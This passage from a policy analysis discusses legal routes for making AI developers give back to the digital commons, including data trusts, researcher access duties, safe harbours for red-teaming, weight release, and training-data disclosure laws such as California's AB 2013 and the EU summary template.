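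Szkalej and Senftleben set out an alternative in which contributors reserve their rights and then permit training under a new licence that requires developers to release the model or attach the same terms to its output. This could work under Article 4, where reserving rights removes the exception, but not against a university using Article 3, or in the United States if training is fair use. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so the new terms would cover only later contributions. A developer that used material under two such licences might be unable to comply with both if each required release on its own terms.

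Programmers have tried a different route by suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over coding tools that were trained on the programmers' open-source code and could reproduce it without the required author names and licence notices. US law forbids removing such information from a work. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), decided on September 16, the Ninth Circuit held that a tool that writes new code without a notice has not removed one. The court did not decide whether the companies had stripped notices before training, because the programmers had not properly raised the point. It said, "The complaint is not about training" (quoted in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

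That argument is untested and would face an obstacle in a second *Kadrey* order, where Chhabria (2025) reasoned that a developer cannot intend to conceal infringement if its use is fair and it believes so. The programmers' two breach-of-contract claims are more promising for anyone who wants a licence to bind a developer. Duane O'Brien, the Open Source Initiative's executive director, told Vaughan-Nichols that the district court still has to decide whether the companies honoured the licences.

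### What CC signals can enforce

Under Creative Commons' June 2025 proposal for CC signals, the manager of a collection attaches a machine-readable request for AI developers. The manager can ask for credit, for money or help for the collection, for a contribution to the wider commons, or for the resulting AI system to be open.

A signal creates no new legal right, so a developer that is legally free to train without permission is also free to ignore the signal. In the EU, a signal might count as a reservation of rights under Article 4, which would give it some force against commercial developers. The wording would matter, because "you may train if you give credit" is not clearly a refusal.

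A website could repeat the request in its terms of service, but whether that would work in the United States is also uncertain. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that copyright law overrode the social network X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts. Credit is the easiest request for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether an answer names its source. "A contribution to the wider commons" is about as vague as the FCC's public-interest standard.

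A statute could still use signals by requiring large developers to record the ones they encounter and publish how they responded. Contributors would decide what to ask for in their signals, but the legal force would come from the statute.

### A public data trust

One person who withholds a blog from a developer has no bargaining power, because the model will be just as good without it. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed to pool that power in a national data trust. A board of trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf and report to the legislature. The scheme has five parts:

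1. **Collection.** The trust scrapes the internet and takes charge of data from the country's users. It also holds the feedback that paid workers give on models' answers.
2. **Gating.** Commercial developers have to come to the trust for this data. The restriction is not aimed at research.
3. **Verification.** The trust checks that a developer which claims to use only the trust's data really does so.
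4. **Audit terms.** In return for the data, a developer accepts regular audits of its model's output and of its filters for low-quality content. The trust can also limit how the developer offers the model, for example by capping the number of requests, so that nobody can flood the web with text.
5. **Royalty.** The developer pays a share of its revenue into funds that support contributors, such as grants for artists. The payments grow as models replace more paid work.

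The audit terms show how much a body with real control over data could demand. They cover both how a developer used the commons and how the model affects the commons afterwards.

A trust's weak point is controlling access to the data. Frontier developers already hold copies of much of the web, and anyone can download Common Crawl's archive. A trust founded today cannot take those copies back. Crawlers can also collect new pages as long as they stay open to readers. Chan and colleagues recognise the further threat that developers may come to rely on text written by models. A developer could use an old model, trained on an old crawl, to write the training data for a new one.

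Verification becomes harder for the same reason. The trust could ask for copies of the model saved at different points in training, rerun short stretches of the training with its own data, and check whether the weights change in the same way. To rule out other sources entirely, it would need records of the whole training run, including reinforcement learning.

A 2% royalty would cost the developer of Model A, the hypothetical frontier model with $5 billion in annual revenue, $100 million a year. The developer will decline the trust's data if using it would raise revenue by only $60 million over what it could earn with the copies it already has. If a law banned the sale of models trained on anything except the trust's data, declining would cost the developer up to $5 billion, so it would pay. But the pressure to pay would then come from the sales ban, and the legislature could have used the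 same power to require audits and royalties directly.

Chan and colleagues propose regulation and positive incentives alongside the trust, so their proposal does not depend on voluntary deals. The trust would probably need a statutory copyright exception, because it would be copying other people's articles and charging for them, which looks less like fair use than training does.

A trust has a much stronger bargaining position with data that was never on the open web, such as health records or unscanned archives. Developers cannot already have copies, and the trust can refuse access without needing every website to restrict access too. But it would have to protect patients' privacy, and its collection would be far smaller than the digital commons.

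### Conditions that the US Constitution forbids

Under the US doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse them. For example, a city does not have to hire gardeners, but if it does, it cannot require them to stop criticising the mayor.

The Supreme Court developed its tests of connection and proportion in disputes over building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. The commission was concerned that the house would block the view from the road, but a path along the sand would not restore that view. The Court struck down the condition because it lacked an "essential nexus", or connection, to the harm.

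In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a shop owner in Oregon wanted to expand, and the city asked for part of the land as a cycle path. The demand was connected to the expansion, since a bigger shop brings more traffic and a path might reduce it. But the city had not shown that the demand was in "rough proportionality" to the extra traffic. The Court later applied both tests, connection and proportionality, to demands for money in 2013 and to conditions that a legislature sets in 2024.

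Courts have not settled whether these tests apply outside land use, but they are a sensible check on any bargain with AI developers. If Congress offered an exception for training, a duty to disclose the training data would clearly relate to the copying, but a duty to test whether the model can help make biological weapons would not, however useful the test. A fee that covers the load on hosts' servers would be easy to defend as proportionate, but a demand for half of the company's shares in exchange for permission to crawl would not.

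The Court applies a different test to duties that burden speech. In 2013 it held that the government could not require health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. The government may decide what its own programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. It could therefore set rules for a model trained on a public supercomputer, but rules about what the developer's other chatbots say would be hard to defend.

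Making a duty a condition of market access raises the question of whether permission to sell counts as a government benefit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require pesticide makers to hand over safety data, including trade secrets, in return for permission to sell. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to let the government take part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest, because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A duty to report safety tests of a dangerous model looks more like the requirement in *Monsanto*, while a duty to surrender the weights before selling an ordinary chatbot looks more like the one in *Horne*.

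A general tax avoids the tests of connection and proportion because it offers nothing in exchange and the Court does not treat ordinary taxes as a taking of property. A tax is therefore safer than a condition if the aim is mainly to raise money.

### Which legal bases reach Models A and B

Crawled pages that are not free to reuse made up 60% of Model A's training data, and freely reusable material made up only 5%. The university's Model B used only freely reusable material.

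| Legal basis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright exception | Reaches the crawled 60%, if copying it would otherwise infringe | Does not reach it, because B already has permission |
| Contributors' licences | Reach at most 5% of the data | Could reach everything except public-domain works |
| Public data body | Only if A wants the body's data | The same, but the body could waive terms for universities |
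| Market access | Yes, wherever A is on sale | Only if giving a model away counts as entering the market |
| Procurement | Only if the developer bids | Unlikely |
| Developer licence | Yes | No, if only large training runs need one |
| General statute | Yes, with a minimum revenue | No |

Contributors' licences produce the worst result because they put the heaviest burden on the university that chose free material, while A's developer could drop its 5% of such material or claim fair use. A copyright exception with terms would apply to the right model, but an appeals court could make it worthless, and A's developer could reduce the exception's reach by buying more licences.

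A drafter who wants to cover A and spare B should start with a general statute that sets a minimum revenue and applies to any model on sale in the jurisdiction, so that developers cannot avoid the duty by training abroad. Legal bases that depend on data could then serve narrower purposes, such as a contract under which a public archive supplies scans in exchange for a copy of the model's weights. Because the statute applies whatever data a model was trained on, its sponsors cannot defend the duty as something owed in return for what the developer received. They have to show that the duty's benefits justify its burdens.

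## Drafting a duty to give access

Whether the benefits of an access duty justify its burdens depends on what "access" means. Answering the public's questions for free uses some of a developer's computing time, whereas giving away a model's weights could make the developer lose most of its business.

### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | Who benefits | What it costs the developer | Best argument from the commons |
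|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable public use | People who cannot pay the market price | Computing for each answer, and some lost subscriptions | The public produced the knowledge (Crowcroft and colleagues) |
| Researcher access | Researchers, and everyone who relies on their findings | Staff time, some secrecy, and perhaps bad publicity | Preventing ruin, because somebody has to monitor the effects on the commons |
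| Access for competitors | New developers and their customers | Sales lost to rivals | "Enough and as good", because early developers crawled a more open web |
| Return of data to the commons | People who maintain or use the commons | Preparing the data, and losing an advantage over rivals | Reciprocity |
| Release of weights | Anyone with the computers to run the model | Sales to everyone who can run or rent a copy instead | Reciprocity, or a share-alike licence where one binds |

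The cost of giving access is easiest to estimate for public use. If ten million people each asked ten free questions a day, and each answer cost a fifth of a cent, the scheme would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. The developer of Model A could afford that out of its $5 billion in revenue. But many companies already offer a free chatbot, so a duty might change nothing unless it specifies which model they must offer and how many questions they must allow.

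In July 2026 the EU issued a binding decision requiring Google to share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure* goes further and proposes compulsory third-party access to the training data of dominant companies. That would help latecomers most, but a developer that copied a text under a copyright exception may have no right to pass it on.

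If a law required developers to give datasets to the commons, as Huang and Siddarth suggested, a collection's maintainers should be able to decline a dataset, because volunteers would have to check it. A developer could return cleaned-up text of public-domain books at little risk to anyone, but chatbot conversation logs are full of private information.

### When AT&T had to share its patents

In the 1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled most of the US telephone network. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment, and Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. The government sued in 1949 to break up this group, known as the Bell System. The case was settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that binds the parties like a court order. The decree required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who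 asked, and later patents at a reasonable price. It also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations are a rough count of later inventions. The economists compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same years and fields that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, the year AT&T offered to license its patents. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the control group.

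Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Four large companies that already had licensing arrangements with Bell did not increase their citations of its patents, which suggests that the decree, rather than general growth in Bell's fields, caused the increase. The study values the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

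In telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, the study found no increase. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. As a witness told Congress, a free patent was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". The published version (Watzinger et al., 2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

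That changed after 1984, when the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that telecommunications patents rose by 19% relative to patents in similar technologies. Bell's patenting fell by about 24%, but it did not produce fewer important inventions.

In *The Private Capture of Public Genius*, Armstrong (2026) applies the story of the AT&T decree to AI labs, pointing out that telephone customers had paid for Bell's research through their bills, much as the public supplied the labs' training data. The decree is good evidence that forced access can help small inventors, but weaker evidence about how a similar duty would affect AI developers' investment. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a steady return, so it had little reason to cut research. A company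 that expects to give away its next model may decide not to build it. The decree limited this problem by making only existing patents free.

Patents issued after the decree could still earn Bell royalties. From early 1955, Bell's pending applications started to take longer than other companies' to become patents. The economists think Bell was delaying them to reduce what it gave away.

### Article 40 and its first year

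Researchers cannot rely on companies to keep access open voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes access compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers ask the company directly for public data. For internal data the procedure is longer:

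1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. If not, the researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, which is a national regulator. This can be the one in the researcher's own country or the one where the company is based.
3. The application has to show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is free of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and is studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children.
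4. The coordinator where the company is based makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's.
5. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
6. If the company does not comply, the European Commission can fine it.

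DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure thoroughly. In February 2026 the Irish regulator told the team that it had not met five of the seven conditions, including proof of its independence and its data security.

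By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September there were still no approvals, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). So after almost a year, no request had got past the regulators, and the companies had not had to refuse any. A new procedure is bound to start slowly, though, and some of these applications may yet succeed.

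The rule on public data is further along. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that a platform may not use prices to keep researchers out, reject them because of their affiliation or location, or ban them by contract from scraping.

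But the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to offer only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Researchers will then be able to request OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT, but the company will probably dispute what counts as "data".

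### Protecting people who test models

A researcher with an ordinary account can find out a lot about a model without internal data. But a good test often looks like misuse. To learn whether a chatbot will help write malware, someone has to ask it to, and the company may close the account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that some researchers avoid such work for fear of the consequences.

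Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing the flaws they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, and independent reviewers decide who qualifies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the brief.

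People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute them for good-faith research under the main anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws, has written a safe harbour that companies can adopt for AI research. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect such research by law.

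A statutory safe harbour would probably cost developers less than any other access duty, since it mostly requires them to refrain from doing something. The good-faith and disclosure rules matter because criminals could pretend to be researchers. But a safe harbour protects only tests that researchers can already run through an account, so it would not let them find out how many readers a chatbot sends to Wikipedia. It also does not help people who cannot afford thousands of test questions. Anthropic runs a programme for outside researchers, but it reviews the applications itself, and its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions receiving thousands of applications a month.

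### Why releasing weights is different

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault, close an abusive account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people have downloaded, even if someone discovers a year later that the model can help to design a biological weapon. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

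The case for releasing model weights is still serious. According to Open Future's summary, a policy brief from late 2023 argued that open weights reduce market concentration, encourage innovation and improve transparency. It found little evidence that open models were riskier than closed ones or existing tools such as search engines. Those are the right comparisons, but the finding was about the models of 2023. Developers now restrict some models to vetted users, and a general duty to release weights would override those restrictions.

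Releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one, but it also adds little access. The public gains most from a release when nothing comparable is available, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

Requiring developers to release a model's weights two years after launch would protect most of their sales, because customers will usually have moved on to newer models. The delay would do less for safety, since instructions for making a weapon can stay useful for decades. A statute could therefore require delayed release unless an independent body finds that releasing the weights would add a serious danger beyond that posed by what is already available. Even with the weights, many universities would need public computing time to run a large model.

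### Graded access

Instead of choosing between a closed model and published weights, a law could give different users different levels of access:

| User | Access |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The model with its usual safeguards |
| Registered researchers | The same model, with protection from lawsuits and suspension |
| Individually vetted researchers | Internal records, or a version with fewer safeguards, in a secure setting |
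| A few accredited teams | The weights themselves, on the developer's computers, with no right to copy them |

The developer can revoke access at any level if a user abuses it. This access also gives people who study the model much of what they would want from published weights, without giving criminals the same help.

Critics object that graded access lets a developer choose who studies its model, so it can admit friendly researchers and exclude those who have embarrassed it. They also object that graded access gives very little back to the commons, because rivals and Wikipedia editors cannot build anything new from a model they may only inspect. The second objection is correct, so anyone who argues from reciprocity will have to ask for something else, such as data.

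A public body could take over the vetting, but Article 40 shows that a regulator can also delay access, and the ABC case shows that officials may have political motives. One solution is to match the procedure to the danger. For ordinary research on a public model, an application could succeed automatically if the regulator misses its deadline. For a model that could help to make weapons, a missed deadline should never count as approval, and a rejected researcher should be able to appeal.

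### A sample clause

The following clause covers researcher access and could form part of a general statute. The numbers are only examples.

> A developer with annual revenue above $500 million shall give researchers access to its models on these terms:
>
> 1. User. The developer shall admit any researcher at a university or non-profit organisation, in any country, whom the Research Access Office has registered. If the Office does not decide within 30 days, the applicant shall count as registered. For a model that the developer offers only to vetted customers, the Office must approve each researcher individually.
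> 2. Object. Access shall cover every version of a model that the developer offers to customers, with the same abilities, while it is on offer and for 12 months afterwards. It shall also cover records of which websites the model's answers cite and how often users follow the links.
> 3. Price. The first $10,000 of use for each project shall be free. Beyond that, the developer may charge no more than the computing cost.
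> 4. Refusal. The developer may refuse, limit or suspend access only to protect personal data or to prevent a specific and serious security risk. It shall give written reasons within 15 days of the request and offer the closest safe alternative. It may not sue a researcher for testing a model in good faith.
> 5. Appeal. The researcher may appeal to an independent tribunal, which shall decide within 30 days. The tribunal may order access and fine the developer for each day of delay.

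Like the C Block rule, the clause lets an official check compliance without judging whether the developer serves the public. Without any one of its terms, a developer could obey the law and still give researchers nothing useful:

| Missing term | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| User | Admit only researchers whose work it already funds |
| Object | Offer an old or weaker model, replace it halfway through a study, or supply yearly totals instead of records |
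| Price | Charge $1 million for each project |
| Refusal | Cite "safety" or "trade secrets" every time |
| Appeal | Refuse for a bad reason and wait until the researcher's grant runs out |

A developer could still partly evade the duty by setting up a friendly non-profit, though it could not use the non-profit to keep other researchers out. It could also exaggerate a security risk, and the tribunal would need technical staff to notice. The link records are the most sensitive, because a list of the pages one person visited can identify that person. The developer could remove names and group the records by website and day, which would still show whether a chatbot sends readers to its sources.

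A clause for competitors would need a sixth term, on reaching customers. Bell's rivals could use its patents for free but could not connect their telephones to the network. A start-up with free model weights could have the same problem if the developer also owns the search engine or phone software through which most people use AI. In that case, the clause should forbid the developer from favouring its own model in those products. It should also cover future models, perhaps at a reasonable price instead of for free, so that a developer gains less by holding a model back until after the cut-off date.

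## Drafting a duty to disclose training data and allow audits

A researcher with unlimited access to a chatbot still can't work out what its developer trained it on. A law can require the developer to disclose this, but it has to specify how much detail the developer must give and who may check it. There are three main depths of disclosure:

| Depth | What the developer provides | Question it can answer | What stays unknown |
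|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Kinds of data, main sources, amounts and dates | What sort of material did the developer use? | Whether it used a particular work |
| Searchable record | A tool for looking up a website or a passage | Did the developer use this site or this text? | Whether the record is complete |
| Independent audit | The data, crawling logs and training records, shown to an inspector in confidence | Are the summary and the record true? | The details that the auditor keeps secret |

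California and the European Union both require a public summary. Neither requires a searchable record or a routine independent audit of the training data.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must publish a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website before offering Californians a generative AI system, even a free one. The duty covers systems released since 2022. The table lists the twelve items the summary must include, with the answers from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is five short paragraphs long.

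| What the law asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
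| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | It gets access to some data through partners |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | They may |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | They may |
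| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still collecting |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI touches on every item without naming any dataset. It is unclear whether that is enough, because the statute does not define "high-level", and Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found no official guidance on the level of detail. The California law firm ECJ doubts that one collective description of all the datasets satisfies the law. If such a description does, a developer that bought ten datasets from a data broker might only have to mention the broker.

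Item 5 treats a Wikipedia article and a pirated novel alike, since both are under copyright. A drafter could fix this by asking separately for the shares of tokens that are openly licensed, in the public domain, licensed from owners, and crawled without a licence.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems offered only to federal agencies. It applies to developers of any size, so the university behind Model B would also have to publish a summary. The law sets no penalty of its own, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

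### What Anthropic and xAI disclosed

Anthropic's document is longer than OpenAI's and answers the items one by one. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, checked it against the statute and found several gaps:

- Anthropic describes its datasets as "billions of tokens". Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the real figure is probably thousands of times larger.
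- For the dates of collection, Anthropic refers readers to the reports it publishes with each model. The report for Claude Opus 4.7, its latest public model when Johnston wrote, did not give the dates.
- It does not say when it first used the datasets.
- It lists public web content and data from third parties, among other sources, but not the printed books that it bought and scanned, which were at issue in *Bartz*.

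Johnston also thinks Claude wrote the document, because its layout is typical of Claude and a detection program classed all of it as machine-written. Who wrote it matters less than its gaps, which a human lawyer could also have left. Johnston still thinks it may be the best of the three disclosures.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, published a short disclosure on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued California to block the law. Like the other two, it names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties. All three companies could have written most of their answers without examining their own data.

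### The European Union's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a standard form for this summary, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". According to an online guide by Kieran Maynard, developers of models that entered the EU market after August 2, 2025 must publish their summaries now, while those with older models have until August 2, 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For the developer of Model A, 3% would be $150 million. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change these dates.

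The threat of fines may have encouraged disclosure. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the Commission could impose fines.

The form covers public datasets, private datasets, crawling, user data and synthetic data separately, and developers disclose more in it than they do under California's list. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, conversations with ChatGPT, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, lists posts from X and anonymised records of people working in Cursor, a coding tool.

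But both companies avoided the most useful question, where large developers are supposed to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by amount of content. OpenAI gave categories instead, such as "legal and government resources", and xAI named only X. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked a box marked "Other", which does not appear in xAI's version of the form. The form's size ranges are also too broad, because a developer with 11 trillion tokens of text and one with 100 trillion tick the same box.

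OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary gives a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to old pages in someone else's archive, but readers have no way to check.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both of the lab's measures and Microsoft's Phi-4 a D and an F. The lab was still evaluating 16 other summaries, including the one for Claude Opus 5.5.

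The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering data, computing, use and impact. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. Part of the fall came from new indicators and the inclusion of several secretive companies for the first time. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, though IBM has less to lose because it does not compete at the frontier.

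### Searching an open corpus

Anyone can find out much more about a model if its developer publishes the training data. For example, the search tool OLMoTrace highlights passages in answers from Ai2's models that appear word for word in the training data, and links to the documents that contain them. The search usually takes a few seconds, even across trillions of tokens.

The search is fast because the software has already listed every position in the training data and sorted the list alphabetically by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase therefore sit next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats this with the remaining half. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

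The index needs about seven bytes per token, so Model A's 20 trillion tokens would take about 140 terabytes. Storing that much is a modest expense for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But a match doesn't show which copy of a sentence the model learned from, and a search for exact words misses paraphrases and translations.

Open data lets outsiders find problems that the developer missed. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, an open collection of links to web images, and found over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and later released a cleaned version. If a company had kept the same collection secret, Thiel could not have checked it. But a public list of links could also lead offenders to such images, so a tool for searching training data should not let people browse all of it.

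### AB 412 and the problem of listing every work

AB 2013 gives an illustrator no way to ask whether a developer used a particular drawing. A second California bill, AB 412, would have provided one. As introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in February 2025, it required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer owners who asked. *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025) allowed an owner who did not receive the required list or notice to sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. If each work counted as a violation, failing to answer the owners of the half a million books in the Anthropic settlement would cost a developer $500 million.

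The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that developers could not comply. A crawled page rarely identifies the owner of everything on it, and one page may contain dozens of works. The Copyright Office's catalogue lists titles and claimants but does not provide a copy of each work to compare with training data. Google could perhaps afford to try, but a start-up could not, so the bill might protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

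The bill's supporters replied that creators cannot enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. They also pointed to the request procedure, in which the owner identifies the work and the developer has to look for it.

The foundation's objection holds for a complete inventory of works and owners, but it is much weaker against a search for a work that the owner supplies, since tools like OLMoTrace already do this for text. Images are harder to match because files get cropped and resized, but software can compare approximate fingerprints. A workable law would therefore require developers to run a search on request, but not to identify every owner in advance. It should also require them to keep the data after training, since they cannot search copies they have deleted.

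OpenAI opposed even telling copyright holders whether their works were in its data. Its copyright counsel, Mark Gray, told legislators in December 2025 that AI companies were collaborating more with rightsholders, and mentioned a contract with the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Such collaboration does little to help an illustrator who has no contract with OpenAI find out whether their work was used.

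### xAI v. Bonta: trade secrets as property

xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could decide how much disclosure a US state can require. xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its property without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government revealed data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, that could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it knew the new terms.

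xAI makes two versions of the argument. The first is that California is seizing its secrets outright, as if it had built a road across xAI's land. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument over a trade secret. The second is that the law interferes with xAI's property so severely that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

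The weakest point of California's AB 2013 is that it covers models released as early as 2022, two years before the governor signed it. A developer that leaves the California market still cannot undo a past release. Drafters can avoid this problem by applying the duty only to future models.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), he found that xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret, but hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts can keep filings confidential, so xAI could describe its secrets in detail without necessarily revealing them to the public.

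xAI's European summary also makes its position harder to defend, because it contains details about sources and dates that xAI says would help its competitors. xAI might answer that it chose what to reveal in Europe and that California could demand more.

### Forced speech and the Zauderer test

The First Amendment limits laws that make people say things as well as laws that silence them. The outcome often depends on which test the court applies:

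| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that target speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of facts about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

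The last test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so, because a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial". In 2019 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radio exposure. That year the court also blocked a San Francisco rule that would have filled 20% of every advertisement for sugary drinks with a health warning, because the city had not justified the size. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social networks report how they define hate speech and disinformation,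 because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

Disclosing the dates when a developer collected its data seems closer to Berkeley's phone notice than to a definition of hate speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that supports California in the case, compares the summary to an ingredient label and urges the court to use the *Zauderer* test. xAI wants that test limited to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) warns that this reasoning could also threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

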